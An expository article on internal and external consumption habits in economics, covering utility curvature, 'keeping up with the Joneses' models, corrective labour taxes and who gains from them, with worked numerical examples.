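# Internal and External Consumption Habits and the Social Value of AI-Driven Growth

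## What are internal and external habits?

In economics, a habit is a standard of living against which a person judges what they consume now. A family that moves from a small flat to a large house is delighted at first but gets used to it, and after a few years would feel a move back as a real loss. The habit is internal if the standard comes from a person's own past consumption, and external if it comes from what other people consume, such as the neighbours' houses. Johns Hopkins University's course notes *Consumption Models with Habit Formation* use the word only for preferences in which higher past consumption makes today's consumption less satisfying, so it has little to do with routines.

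The two kinds of habit can lead people to spend in much the same way but have different implications for the value of economic growth. If part of everyone's extra spending only keeps pace with everyone else's, a society gains less from growing richer than its members' own choices suggest. That affects how much a society should pay or risk for faster growth, including any growth from artificial intelligence.

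### Utility and curvature

Economists represent a person's satisfaction from consumption by a number, utility. The gain from one more dollar of consumption is marginal utility, and it falls as people get richer. Curvature, written γ, measures how fast it falls. The usual formula is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption. Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm takes its place and u(c) = log c.

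If one person lives on $40,000 a year and another on $80,000, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer person when γ = 1, a quarter as much when γ = 2, and an eighth as much when γ = 3. A 10% raise adds the same utility for both people when γ = 1, but half as much for the richer one when γ = 2.

Nothing in this formula depends on what anyone else consumes, or on what the same person consumed last year.

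### From Duesenberry to Abel

The economist James Duesenberry rejected that independence in a 1949 book on saving and consumption. According to *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics* (McCormick, 2018), he was trying to explain why the United States had not saved a larger share of its income as it grew richer, even though in any given year richer households save a larger share than poorer ones. He proposed the relative income hypothesis, which holds that people care about their consumption relative to that of others. If everyone's income grows at the same rate, relative positions don't change, so no one has a reason to save a larger share.

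In one example, Duesenberry argued that self-esteem could be part of why people work hard for a Buick instead of a Chevrolet, even if they believe they want it for its speed or comfort. Abel (2003), in *Optimal Taxation When Consumers Have Endogenous Benchmark Levels of Consumption*, quotes the passage and updates it with the sport utility vehicles in suburban car parks, whose owners seldom drive them off-road. Abel acknowledges that incomes, prices and the qualities of the cars might explain the fashion just as well. He assumes that people's satisfaction depends on what others consume and works out what follows.

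Duesenberry's theory lost ground in the 1950s to theories in which people plan their spending around their own lifetime resources. It came back through finance. Over almost a century, American shares had earned about six percentage points a year more than safe government bills, and the standard utility formula could not produce so wide a gap at believable values of γ. The utility function in Abel (1990), *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, includes the standard formula, an internal habit and an external habit as special cases. For some parameter values, both kinds of habit produce a gap as large as the historical one, but this is only indirect evidence about envy.

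Campbell, in *Notes on Exotic Utility Functions*, sets out the formula for students. Let c₋₁ be a person's own consumption last year and C₋₁ the average person's consumption last year. The reference level X is a weighted (geometric) average of the two,

X = c₋₁^D × C₋₁^(1−D),

and utility depends on this year's consumption divided by X^η, where η sets how much the reference matters. The parameter D moves the reference from one source to the other. Suppose that you consumed $40,000 last year and the average person $60,000. With D = 1 your reference is your own $40,000, and the habit is internal. With D = 0 it is the average, $60,000, and the habit is external. With D = ½ it is about $49,000.

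These models usually assume that everyone is identical, so each person's consumption ends up equal to the average, and X is the same whatever the value of D. D still matters because people choose their own consumption, and so shape their own consumption history, but take the average as given. *Equity Premia with Benchmark Levels of Consumption* (Abel 2006) makes this distinction.

Someone with an internal habit who looks ahead knows that spending more today will raise the standard that next year has to meet. The Johns Hopkins notes show this as an extra term that counts against spending now, which makes the person more willing to delay spending and save. With an external habit the term disappears, because each person's spending raises next year's standard for other people instead. *By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999), whose model of the stock market made the external version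 popular, uses it partly because dropping the term simplifies the mathematics.

Authors use different terms for the two kinds of habit. Abel (2006) uses "habit formation" only for habits based on a person's own past consumption, and says "consumption externalities" where Campbell and Cochrane say "external habit". Carroll, Overland and Weil (1997), in *Comparison Utility in a Growth Model*, call internal habits "inward-looking" and external habits "outward-looking".

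### Two ways to write the comparison

Most models with an external habit use one of two formulas. The first subtracts the reference level from the person's consumption. Ljungqvist and Uhlig, in *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*, write the consumption part of utility as

(c − αC)^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with C for average consumption and α somewhere from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Only the part of your consumption above αC counts. Suppose that everyone, you included, consumes $60,000 and α is ½. The part that counts is $30,000. If you alone earn and spend another $1,000, it rises to $31,000. If everyone does, the reference goes up by $500 and the part that counts rises only to $30,500. So α is the share of a general rise in consumption that comparison with others cancels. (The version with an internal habit is the same, with the person's own past consumption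 in place of C.)

Fisher and Heijdra (2008), in *Keeping up with the Ageing Joneses*, divide c − αC by 1 − α, so that the expression equals each person's consumption when everybody consumes the same amount. This makes it easier to interpret without changing the role of α.

The second formula divides instead of subtracting. Utility depends on c/C^η, again with curvature γ:

(c/C^η)^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

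The expression c/C^η can be rewritten as c^(1−η) × (c/C)^η, a weighted geometric average of a person's consumption and its ratio to average consumption, where η is the weight on the ratio. At η = 0, only the person's own consumption matters. At η = ½, a person who consumes $40,000 where the average is $40,000 is as well off as one who consumes $80,000 where the average is $160,000, because consuming twice as much offsets consuming only half the average.

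For small changes, and when everyone consumes the same amount, η in the ratio form, like α in the difference form, is the share of a private gain that disappears when everyone gains equally. The size of that share is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

The two forms diverge when consumption falls close to the reference. In the difference form, the curvature of a person's utility with respect to their own consumption is γ divided by the share of consumption above the reference. With γ = 2 and half of consumption above the reference, curvature is 4. In Cochrane's lecture notes, *Habits*, the calibration of his model with Campbell also sets γ to 2, but only about 5% of consumption lies above the habit, so curvature is around 40. A recession that pushes consumption towards the habit raises curvature further, which is how the model explains why investors demand such high returns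 in bad times. However, the formula has no meaning once consumption drops below the reference.

The ratio form works at any positive level of consumption, and with an external habit the individual's curvature stays at γ. This makes it easier to solve but less useful for explaining why attitudes to risk change over the business cycle.

In the extreme case of η = 1, people care only about the ratio, so doubling everyone's consumption would make no one better off. Abel's 1990 paper used this value in its numerical examples, where it caused no problem because total output was set outside the model. Abel ruled it out in his 2003 work on taxes because the question of how rich a society should be makes no sense when η = 1.

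Both forms also keep the weight on comparison fixed however rich people become. In *Human, All Too Human Growth*, Turri (2026) objects to this in the ratio form, which he calls the standard one in macroeconomics. He points to an old idea in psychology and economics that comparison matters more once people have met their basic needs, and he proposes a formula that reflects this. If he is right, a value of η that fits today's incomes would understate the role of comparison in a much richer society.

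### Current or past consumption

In English idiom, the Joneses are the neighbours whose purchases one tries to match. Economists say people are "keeping up with the Joneses" when they compare their consumption with what others consume now, and "catching up with the Joneses" when they compare it with what others consumed in the past. Abel introduced the latter term in 1990 for a reference level equal to last year's average consumption.

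The past need not mean last year alone. In the catching-up version of their model, Ljungqvist and Uhlig let the reference adjust gradually:

X = (1−φ) × αC₋₁ + φX₋₁.

Each year the reference keeps a fraction φ of its old value and takes the rest from last year's average consumption, scaled by α. At φ = 0 it depends only on last year's average. At φ = 0.8 it closes a fifth of the gap to a new level each year, so it gets halfway there in about three years. Campbell and Cochrane also prefer a slow reference, arguing that other people's consumption normally takes time to affect what a person is used to.

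Some of the difference comes from how long a period lasts in the model. Abel's 1990 model has periods of one year, and the reference lags by one period. His 2003 model has periods of half an adult lifetime and uses the current average, which is sensible because a neighbour's car bought three years ago belongs to the same period as one bought today. The timing matters for policy because harm to others that arrives later counts for less today.

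### The planner and the tax

Economists compare two outcomes to see how an external habit affects a whole economy. Ljungqvist and Uhlig do this in a simple model where many identical people choose how much to work, output is proportional to work, and they consume all the output. People dislike work and get utility from consumption in the difference form.

In the competitive equilibrium, each person does the best they can for themselves, taking the wage, taxes and everyone else's consumption as given, and the average consumption they expect is the average that results. In the other outcome, a planner, an imagined decision-maker, chooses for everyone to maximise their welfare. The planner has the same technology and hours in the day, and the planner's only advantage is knowing that average consumption rises when everyone consumes more.

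If the $1,000 is pay for a few weeks of Saturday shifts, each worker compares the lost Saturdays with a rise from $30,000 to $31,000 in the consumption that counts, and may well decide the work is worth it. The planner compares the same loss with a rise from $30,000 to $30,500. For some values of a free Saturday, everyone takes the shifts even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

The missing $500 is an externality, an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser does not pay for. Here a rise in other people's consumption makes a person worse off, which economists call jealousy. The example also assumes, as Ljungqvist and Uhlig explicitly do, that people compare cars and houses but not free time. The conclusion would weaken if people also envied each other's leisure.

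A corrective tax set at the right rate closes the gap between the private choice and the planner's. In Ljungqvist and Uhlig's model, the government taxes all labour income at a flat rate and returns the revenue in equal lump sums. Suppose the rate is 20% and everyone earns $50,000. Each person pays $10,000 and receives $10,000, so the average person can afford what they could before. But another hour of work now brings in only 80% of its wage, because the rebate doesn't depend on how much any one person works. People therefore work and consume a little less.

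It is hard to tell from people's behavior which kind of habit they have. Cochrane gives an example in which the reference builds up steadily from past consumption and the interest rate is constant. A person with an internal habit then values an extra dollar at a fixed fraction of what it is worth to a person with an external habit. Saving and asset prices depend only on the value of a dollar this year relative to next year, so the fraction cancels and the two economies look identical. Cochrane adds that the difference is still "huge" for policy and welfare. People with an internal habit subtract the harm from a higher standard from what they are willing to pay, but under an external habit nobody does, because the harm falls on other people. People may therefore be willing to pay more for extra consumption than it is worth to all of them together, and the question is when that happens and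 how large the difference is.

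## Why does an external habit make people consume too much, and what tax corrects it?

Workers ignore how their spending affects others, so they work too much. Ljungqvist and Uhlig calculate how much this lengthens working hours and what tax rate would correct it.

### The one-period model

A person who works n hours and consumes c, while the average person consumes C, has utility

(c − αC)^(1−γ) / (1−γ) − An.

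The new term, An, is the utility lost by working n hours. Each hour lowers utility by the same amount, A. An hour of work produces θ dollars' worth of goods, so θ is both productivity and the wage before tax. The government taxes all earnings at rate τ and rebates the revenue equally.

An extra hour leaves a worker with (1−τ)θ more dollars, each worth the marginal utility (c − αC)^(−γ). Workers add hours until the gain from one more just equals its cost:

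(1−τ) × θ × (c − αC)^(−γ) = A.

Workers take C as given, but they all choose the same c, so C equals c. The part of consumption that counts toward utility is then (1−α)C.

The planner knows this in advance. An extra hour from everyone produces θ dollars each but raises the part that counts by only (1−α)θ, so the planner stops adding hours when

(1−α) × θ × ((1−α)C)^(−γ) = A.

When c equals C, the two conditions differ only in their first factor and coincide when τ = α, so the corrective tax rate on labour income is α. For example, if comparison cancels half of every general rise in consumption, the tax takes half of every extra dollar earned, and workers then weigh an hour of work as the planner does.

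The tax rate doesn't depend on productivity. A more productive worker gains more from an hour of work, but comparison with others cancels the same share of the gain whatever the worker's productivity. A government that knew α could therefore set the rate once and keep it through booms, recessions and long-run growth. The rate doesn't depend on A or γ either.

γ does affect how far people overshoot without a tax. Solving both conditions for C shows that untaxed consumption is (1/(1−α))^(1/γ) times the planner's level. Take the people who each consume $60,000, and suppose they earn it in 2,000 hours at $30 an hour. With α = ½ and γ = 2 they consume 1.41 times as much as the planner would choose. The planner would have everyone work 1,414 hours and consume about $42,400. The part that counts falls from $30,000 to $21,200, and in return each person gets 586 hours a year back, which is more than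 fourteen 40-hour weeks.

One person cannot achieve this alone, because if they cut back to 1,414 hours while everyone else carried on as before, their reference level would still be $30,000 and only $12,400 of their consumption would count. If everyone faces a 50% tax, each person earns $42,400, pays $21,200 in tax and gets $21,200 back, and nobody wants to work more than 1,414 hours.

The same rule holds if people care about the ratio of their consumption to the average. *Status Effects, Public Goods Provision, and the Excess Burden* (Wendner and Goulder, 2008) uses a model in which utility depends on leisure, a person's own consumption and that ratio. The corrective tax rate equals the share of the marginal utility of consumption that comes from the ratio. If a fifth of the value of the last dollar spent comes from improving one's relative position, the rate is 20%.

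The consumption externality share, m, is the fraction of the private marginal value of consumption that the loss to other people offsets. The planner values an extra dollar at (1 − m) times its private value, and the corrective tax rate is m. In the one-period models, m equals α, or η in the ratio form.

### When the standard takes time to rise

The link between m and α is weaker if people compare themselves with what others consumed in the past. In the catching-up version, the reference level X keeps a fraction φ of its previous value each year, so the harm from spending today comes later and is discounted. With a discount factor β of 0.97, utility next year counts 97% as much as utility this year.

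The worker's condition is the same as before, with X in place of αC. The planner's condition gains a term:

(C − X)^(−γ) = A/θ + α(1−φ)μ.

On the left is the value of one more dollar of consumption today. The first term on the right is the cost of the work that produces it. The second is the damage to the future: the dollar raises next year's reference level by α(1−φ), and μ is the total utility that each dollar of higher reference level costs from next year on. (A forward-looking person with an internal habit faces the same condition, but the damage falls on that person.)

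Suppose productivity is constant, so that a dollar is worth the same every year. An extra dollar consumed today raises the reference level by α(1−φ) next year, by φ times that the year after, and so on. Discounting each year's harm and adding it up gives

α(1−φ) × (β + β²φ + β³φ² + …) = αβ(1−φ) / (1−βφ),

which is both m and the corrective tax rate.

When φ = 0, only last year's consumption matters and the rate is αβ. With β = 0.97, it is 19.4% for α = 0.2, 48.5% for α = 0.5 and 77.6% for α = 0.8. These rates are slightly below α because the harm comes a year later and is discounted. The rate is lower when the reference adjusts more slowly. At α = 0.5, it falls to 43.3% if φ = 0.8 and to 30.9% if φ = 0.95, when the reference closes only a twentieth of its gap with consumption each year.

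An earlier version of the paper, Ljungqvist and Uhlig (1998), *Catching up with the Keynesians*, took its parameter values from Campbell and Cochrane's work on the stock market and arrived at labour taxes of around 50%. This is well below the 95% that the one-period rule would give if only a twentieth of consumption lay above the reference. Slow adjustment and discounting probably explain much of the difference. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, the reference level follows a nonlinear rule, and the 1998 version found that bunching consumption in time can raise welfare under that rule, so the simple tax formula doesn't carry over to their model unchanged.

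### Why the tax rises in booms

With a lag, the best tax rate also moves with the business cycle. In an unusually productive year that won't last, people consume a lot, so an extra dollar is worth little to them. Spending it raises the standard that hurts them the next year, when productivity is back to normal and each dollar is worth more. The harm is therefore large relative to the benefit, so m is high and the best tax rises. In a recession, an extra dollar is worth a lot and its harm comes in a better year, so the tax should fall. Without the lag, the benefit and the harm arrive together and change in proportion, so the rate stays constant in the one-period model.

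The government restrains spending in a boom only because people would otherwise get one another used to a standard of living that they can't easily keep up. The policy resembles the Keynesian advice to cool the economy in booms and stimulate it in slumps, but the reasoning doesn't involve unemployment or weak demand.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig derive how big the adjustment should be. Let ψ be the fraction of a productivity shock that survives to the next year, and let δ = β(φ + α(1−φ)). When productivity is 1% above normal, the ratio of tax to after-tax income should be (1−ψ)/(1−δψ) per cent above normal. If the shock lasts only one year, ψ = 0 and the ratio moves one for one with productivity. If it fades very slowly, ψ is near 1 and the ratio hardly moves, because next year will be nearly as good as this one. A permanent improvement gives no reason to change the tax.

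In the paper's main example, ψ = 0.9, α = 0.8, β = 0.97 and φ = 0. When productivity rises by 1%, the corrective tax rate rises from 77.60% to 77.66%. Because workers keep only about 22.4 cents of each dollar, this small increase means their after-tax wage rises by 0.74% instead of 1%. The adjustment reduces the rise in consumption by about a quarter.

### What the tax is worth

To measure the effects on welfare, Ljungqvist and Uhlig simulated 10,000 random histories of productivity, each 1,100 periods long, and dropped the first 100 periods of each. They ran every history without a tax, with the tax fixed at its steady rate, and with the tax adjusted every period. They compared average welfare in each case with welfare in an economy where the planner decides everything and productivity never changes. The welfare loss is the percentage by which one person's consumption would have to fall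 in the planner's economy to leave that person as badly off as in the simulated economy.

The table gives their results for an economy with no tax and small shocks (a standard deviation of 1%). The consumption ratios follow from their steady-state formulas.

| α | Corrective tax | Untaxed consumption ÷ planner's, γ = 1.5 | Loss without tax, γ = 1.5 | Untaxed consumption ÷ planner's, γ = 5 | Loss without tax, γ = 5 |
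|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.4% | 1.15 | 1.4% | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 1.56 | 7.8% | 1.14 | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 77.6% | 2.71 | 11.8% | 1.35 | 2.9% |

The corrective tax is the same for both values of γ, but the loss is about four times as large at γ = 1.5. With low curvature, an extra dollar keeps most of its value as people consume more, so an inflated reward for work leads them to work many more hours. With high curvature, their hours increase little, so there is less overwork to correct. A large loss therefore requires both a high α and hours that respond strongly to what people earn.

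Nearly all the benefit comes from having a tax at all, although the Keynesian result is the paper's theme. Adjusting the tax over the cycle added almost nothing. The largest gain over a fixed rate was 0.007% of consumption, or about $4 a year for someone who consumes $60,000, and that was with shocks four times as big. Ljungqvist and Uhlig call the cyclical changes "extreme 'fine-tuning'".

These losses are measured as a cut in one person's consumption, with everyone else's consumption, and so the reference level, unchanged. If everyone's consumption fell together and permanently, the reference level would fall too, and the cut would have to be 1/(1−α) times as large to do the same damage. At α = 0.8 and γ = 1.5, the 11.8% loss for one person is equivalent to a shared cut of 59%. At α = 0.5, the 7.8% loss is equivalent to a shared cut of about 16%. The shared cut is the more natural measure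 for a society deciding about its consumption as a whole, and it makes the failure to tax look far more serious.

The second is the assumption that the last hour of work is no more tiring than the first. It makes hours very responsive, so untaxed consumption can reach 2.71 times the planner's level. If the cost of an extra hour rose with the square of hours worked, untaxed consumption would be 1.53 times the planner's level, and the loss would be smaller. The tax rate would stay the same, because the cost of work enters the worker's condition and the planner's in the same way.

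### Leisure, market power and capital

The rule that the tax equals α also relies on people comparing their consumption but not their free time. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2009), in *Conspicuous Leisure*, let them compare both. Someone who works longer then harms others by consuming more but also does them a favour, because average leisure falls and everyone else's free time looks better by comparison. Let b be the share of the value of an extra hour off that comes from having more free time than others. If everyone has the same α and b, and the government can redistribute income without discouraging work, the best tax on the last dollar earned by a person with wage w is

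α − b × (1−α)/(1−b) × (average wage / w).

With α = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the rate is 37.5% at the average wage, 25% at half the average and about 44% at twice the average. The rate is lower at low wages because low-paid workers give up more hours of leisure for each dollar they earn, which benefits others who compare their own leisure with theirs. If people compare leisure as much as consumption, so that b is also 0.5, the rate at the average wage is zero, and someone on half the average wage should get a 50% subsidy.

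So a corrective tax on the average worker is justified only if people compare their consumption with others' more strongly than they compare their leisure. Survey evidence suggests they do. Wendner and Goulder cite several surveys in which leisure was the least status-driven of all the goods asked about, and in one of them its status share was not reliably different from zero. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman read the evidence the same way but note that there isn't much of it.

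Market power lowers the tax in a similar way. Firms that face little competition pay workers less than the value of what they produce, which already discourages work. Guo (2005), *Tax Policy Under Keeping Up with the Joneses and Imperfect Competition*, finds that the best labour tax is still constant but can be positive or negative, depending on whether the consumption externality or monopoly power is stronger. Gurdgiev (2005), *Optimal Taxation Policy in the Presence of Comprehensive Reference Externalities*, a draft that builds on Guo's model, gives a rate of (α − p)/(1 − p) when monopoly profits take a share p of national income and nobody compares working hours. With p = 0.2, the rate is a 37.5% tax for α = 0.5 but a 12.5% subsidy for α = 0.1. These models also allow longer hours to become more tiring, and with p = 0 the rate is again α.

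Guo and Gurdgiev both include capital, which Ljungqvist and Uhlig left out. Without capital, people can't save in good years for bad ones, and this might exaggerate the swings that the tax has to dampen. To check, Ljungqvist and Uhlig calculated how much the interest rate would move. With a constant tax and ψ = 0.9, a 1% rise in productivity changes it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so people would have little reason to shift consumption between years. This is a reasonable defence of their results on the business cycle, but it doesn't settle whether an external habit makes a society save too much or too little over the long run.

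### Unequal incomes

When everyone is identical, each person gets back what they pay in tax, but real taxes move money between people. Ljungqvist and Uhlig cite a 1995 result by Mats Persson that high taxes can still make everyone better off if pre-tax incomes are similar enough. When incomes differ widely, some high earners lose, and the best tax rate depends on how much weight the government gives them.

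FitzRoy, Jin and Nolan (2023), in *Higher tax and less work*, keep Ljungqvist and Uhlig's utility function but let wages differ, and use a flat tax to pay for an equal basic income. They prove that the best rate is always above α if the government gives low earners at least as much weight as high earners. Raising the tax slightly from α makes people work a little less, but the lost output does no net harm because the gain from less comparison just offsets it. The net effect is a transfer from people with above-average earnings to people with below-average earnings, who need the money more.

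Their formulas combine the two purposes simply. Let t₀ be the rate the government would choose to reduce inequality if nobody compared consumption. People should then keep a share (1−α) × (1−t₀) of each dollar. If α is 0.5, a government that would tax at 30% for equality alone should tax at 65%, since people should keep half of 70 cents, or 35 cents, of each dollar.

The original rule still holds in Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's model if nobody compares leisure and the government has other ways of redistributing that don't discourage work. The best marginal tax rate then equals the average α for rich and poor alike. The rate exceeds α in FitzRoy and colleagues' model because one flat tax has to both correct the externality and redistribute income.

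FitzRoy and colleagues also doubt that any government can measure α, and suggest a rule that avoids it. In their model, stronger comparison draws more people into work and lengthens everyone's hours. If the tax stays the same, stronger comparison hurts low earners most. If the tax was right to begin with, the government can raise it until employment returns to its previous level. Assuming the original tax was right is a lot to assume, but governments already measure employment.

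### The rebate and existing taxes

The government has to return the revenue to people as cash or as public services that they value about as much. Suppose the government in the one-period example collected its 50% tax and wasted the money. People's chosen consumption in this model depends only on the after-tax wage, so each would still consume $42,400, but they would have to work 2,828 hours to pay for it. They would be worse off than with no tax.

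Wendner and Goulder study governments that can't use lump-sum taxes, so they tax consumption or labour to fund public services. Economists usually estimate that such taxes cost society more than they raise, by an amount called the excess burden, because they discourage work. If people already work too much, discouraging work is a benefit up to a point. Wendner and Goulder show that the excess burden of a small tax increase is negative when the rate is below the corrective rate, zero at that rate and positive above it. Using survey and happiness-based estimates of status effects, they find that the excess burden of existing US labour taxes is much lower than most earlier studies found, and in some plausible cases negative.

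The corrective tax is therefore a target for the total rate, and existing taxes count towards it. Yan, Feng and Ng (2020), in *Do We Need Ramsey Taxation?*, argue that most taxes in most countries are already largely corrective once pollution and competition for status are taken into account. How much room existing taxes leave for a further corrective tax depends on α. In the one-period model, a marginal tax rate of 40% is well above the corrective rate if α is 0.2, but below it if α is 0.5.

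## Which kinds of comparison with others cause overconsumption?

The corrective tax depends on how much of each private gain is cancelled by comparison with others. Dupor and Liu (2003), in *Jealousy and Equilibrium Overconsumption*, show that copying neighbours' spending is distinct from being hurt by it, and that only the harm makes people consume too much. The size of the tax therefore can't be inferred from how much people copy their neighbours.

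### Jealousy and keeping up

Let a person's utility from consumption be u(c, C), where c is their own consumption and C the average. Dupor and Liu call it jealousy when a rise in C lowers u with c held fixed. Chen and Hsu (2007) use "admiring" for the opposite case, in which a rise in C raises u.

Dupor and Liu also give "keeping up with the Joneses" a narrower meaning than the one about timing, in which people keep up if a rise in C makes an extra dollar of their own consumption more valuable to them. *Choosing to keep up with the Joneses* (Barnett, Bhattacharya and Bunzel, 2008) adds that this value is measured relative to the value of leisure, a qualification that makes no difference if the disutility of work doesn't depend on anyone's consumption. A neighbour's new kitchen causes jealousy if it makes yours look shabby, and keeping up if it also makes you keener to replace yours.

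In the one-period model, jealousy causes overconsumption. Let u₁ be the value to you of an extra dollar of your own consumption, and u₂ the effect on you of an extra dollar of average consumption, C. With θ again the wage and A the disutility of an hour's work, the worker's condition is θ × u₁ = A and the planner's is θ × (u₁ + u₂) = A. They differ only by u₂, which is negative under jealousy, so the planner chooses fewer hours and people left to themselves work and consume too much. The consumption externality share m is −u₂/u₁. Keeping up concerns how u₁ changes when C rises. It affects whether a worker puts in more hours when the neighbours spend more, but it doesn't create a gap between the worker's condition and the planner's.

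### Overwork without copying

Suppose utility from consumption is log c − η log C, the ratio form from the first section with γ = 1. The marginal utility of consumption is then 1/c, whatever the neighbours consume, so there is jealousy but no keeping up.

Suppose η is 0.2 and people choose to work 2,000 hours at $30 an hour and consume $60,000. If their neighbours' consumption doubled, they would feel worse off but still work 2,000 hours, so a researcher looking for peer effects on spending would find none. Yet the planner would have everyone work 1,600 hours and consume $48,000, a change worth as much to people as a 2.7% rise in everyone's consumption. The corrective tax is 20%, as the usual rule implies.

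The result doesn't depend on logarithms. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) considers people who divide their income between visible goods and everything else, and whose status simply adds to or subtracts from their other satisfactions. The outcome is inefficient even though how much they overspend on visible goods depends on their rank and not on how much others spend.

### Copying without overwork

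Now suppose that people like to see others do well. They might live on a street where well-kept houses make the whole street nicer, especially for those who have kept up their own. Let utility be

(cC^η)^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with γ = ½ and η = 0.2. When the neighbours consume 10% more, an extra dollar of a person's own consumption becomes more valuable, and they raise their consumption by 1.9%. They seem to be in a race with their neighbours, but the neighbours' spending is good for them. Since nobody takes into account the benefit that their own spending brings to others, everyone consumes too little. People who choose to work 1,300 hours a year would all be better off if they all worked about 2,050. The right policy is a subsidy of 20 cents for each dollar earned, paid for by an equal lump-sum tax on everyone.

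The table compares several utility functions in the one-period model, with α or η equal to 0.2 throughout.

| Utility from consumption | Effect of others' spending | Change in own consumption when others' rises 10% | Corrective tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference form, any γ | Harmful | +2.0% | 20% |
| Ratio form, γ = 2 | Harmful | +1.0% | 20% |
| Ratio form, γ = 1 (log) | Harmful | 0 | 20% |
| Ratio form, γ = ½ | Harmful | −1.9% | 20% |
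| Admiration, γ = ½ | Beneficial | +1.9% | −20% |
| Admiration, γ = 2 | Beneficial | −0.9% | −20% |

In the ratio form, people are always jealous, but Abel notes that they keep up with their neighbours only when γ is above 1. When γ is below 1, people respond to richer neighbours by working less, but they still work too much. People with the difference form copy their neighbours almost as much as admirers with γ = ½ do, although the former need a tax and the latter a subsidy.

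### What people's choices reveal

When people take average consumption as given, their choices reveal only u₁, because adding any term that depends on C alone to their utility wouldn't change how much they work, spend or save. Researchers therefore can't measure m from data on copying unless they also assume a formula that links the two. The difference form does this by making α both the strength of copying and the size of the harm, so an economist who estimates α from copying and uses it to set a tax is relying on that assumption for the size of the harm.

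The same is true of asset prices, which depend on how much more a dollar is worth in bad years than in good ones. With log utility, jealousy of any strength leaves these prices the same as if nobody compared themselves with others, but keeping up changes them. In the ratio form with γ = 5 and η = ½, a 2% fall in your consumption alone raises the value of a dollar to you by about 11%. If everyone's consumption falls by 2%, that value rises by only about 6%, because your neighbours are consuming less too. This is why Dupor and Liu conclude that keeping up matters for asset prices and jealousy matters for how much people consume.

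Choices between groups of people are more informative, because a person who changes neighbourhood or employer also changes C. *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* (Langtry, 2023) models a labour market in which people compare themselves with their co-workers. Some skilled workers, those with the weakest social networks, accept lower pay to work where they rank higher among their co-workers. If real workers do this, it is evidence of jealousy, although a worker might also accept lower pay for a shorter commute or a kinder boss. Reported happiness also provides direct evidence about u₂. *Keeping Up with the Jansens* (van Rooij, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) studies it alongside spending in a randomised trial with Dutch households.

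### Jealousy without overconsumption

Jealousy causes overconsumption in the one-period model because people compare what they consume but not what they give up for it. Arrow and Dasgupta (2009) asked whether comparison distorts an economy at all. In *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*, Quintana-Domeque and Turino (2015) find that it always does if people buy both visible and non-visible goods and compare only the visible ones. People then spend too much on visible goods, such as cars and clothes, because they ignore the harm to others, and too little on the rest.

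Comparisons don't cause overconsumption if people compare their overall satisfaction with life. Suppose that V is the satisfaction someone gets from consumption and leisure together, and that their utility is V minus a fraction of the average person's V. They can get ahead only by increasing their own V, which they wanted to do anyway, so they choose the same hours as they would without envy. The planner chooses those hours too. *A pure hedonic theory of utility and status* (2019) develops a theory of this kind, and its subtitle calls such comparisons "unhappy but efficient". I doubt that people can see a neighbour's overall satisfaction as easily as a neighbour's car, but the case shows that envy alone doesn't justify a tax on work.

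Envy can also reduce production. *The Two Sides of Envy* (Gershman, 2011) models two people who can improve their relative position either by producing more or by damaging what the other produces. If property is secure and the two start out fairly equal, they compete peacefully and work too much. If property is insecure and inequality is high, the richer person deliberately produces less to avoid provoking the poorer one. Gershman cites the anthropologist George Foster's example of a fairly wealthy peasant in Tzintzuntzan, Mexico, who refused to lay a tile floor for fear of his neighbours' envy. More secure property rights would end that fear, but the resulting competition can leave people less happy than before.

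### When higher costs help

Keeping up spreads the harm but doesn't cause it. In the difference form with α = ½, a person spends 50 cents more for each extra dollar their reference group spends. If Ann spends $1,000 more, Bob, who compares himself only with Ann, spends $500 more, and Carol, who compares herself only with Bob, spends $250 more. Langtry finds that even if only a few people start comparing themselves more strongly with others, consumption rises and welfare falls for everyone.

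Langtry also finds that a higher marginal cost of consumption can make people better off. In the one-period model, suppose that every dollar takes 1% more work to earn. People lose 1% of their total effort on what they already consume, but they also cut their consumption by about 1/γ per cent. The last dollar a person consumed was worth only the effort of earning it, so giving it up does not make them worse off. But when everyone consumes less, the reference level falls, and each person gains a share α of the value of the consumption given up. This gain is α/γ per cent of total effort, so it exceeds the 1% loss only if α is greater than γ.

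With α = ½ and γ = ¼, a 10% rise in the effort needed for each unit of consumption cuts consumption by almost a third and leaves everyone better off. Higher productivity reduces that effort, so it would leave everyone worse off. This can happen only if γ is below α, which is always below 1. At the γ values of 1.5 and 5 that Ljungqvist and Uhlig used, people still gain from higher productivity, even though they respond by working more than the planner would like. A corrective tax helps at any value of γ because it uses up no effort when the revenue is returned.

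### Who gains from the correction

When everyone is identical, the right tax benefits everyone. Hopkins instead lets incomes differ and gives people separate feelings about those who consume more than they do and those who consume less. Hopkins calls preferences rivalrous if people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. If the two feelings are equally strong, the comparison depends only on the gap between a person's visible consumption and the average, which is the usual external habit.

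In one of his examples, each dollar of a person's visible consumption above the average counts as $1.50. Everyone would spend half their income on visible goods if they didn't compare themselves with others, but comparison makes them each spend an extra tenth of the average income. If the average is $60,000, that is an extra $6,000 each, which is 20% of income for someone who earns $30,000 and 5% for someone who earns $120,000. If the rich then earn more and the average rises to $80,000, a person who still earns $60,000 spends another $2,000 on visible goods and is worse off.

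Hopkins models a planner who chooses how people divide their incomes but can't move income between them. He proves that if preferences are rivalrous, this planner would reduce visible consumption at every income level, and everyone would be better off.

The result changes if people compare themselves only with those above them, an extreme form of the common finding that people mind falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead. The richest person then envies nobody and already spends as they like, but their spending hurts everyone below. The planner would make them spend less, which would leave them worse off. Hopkins compares them to a factory that pollutes a river and suffers none of the harm downstream. Because the total gain exceeds the loss, some set of taxes and subsidies could compensate the rich, but it might have to tax poor people's ordinary spending to subsidise that of the rich.

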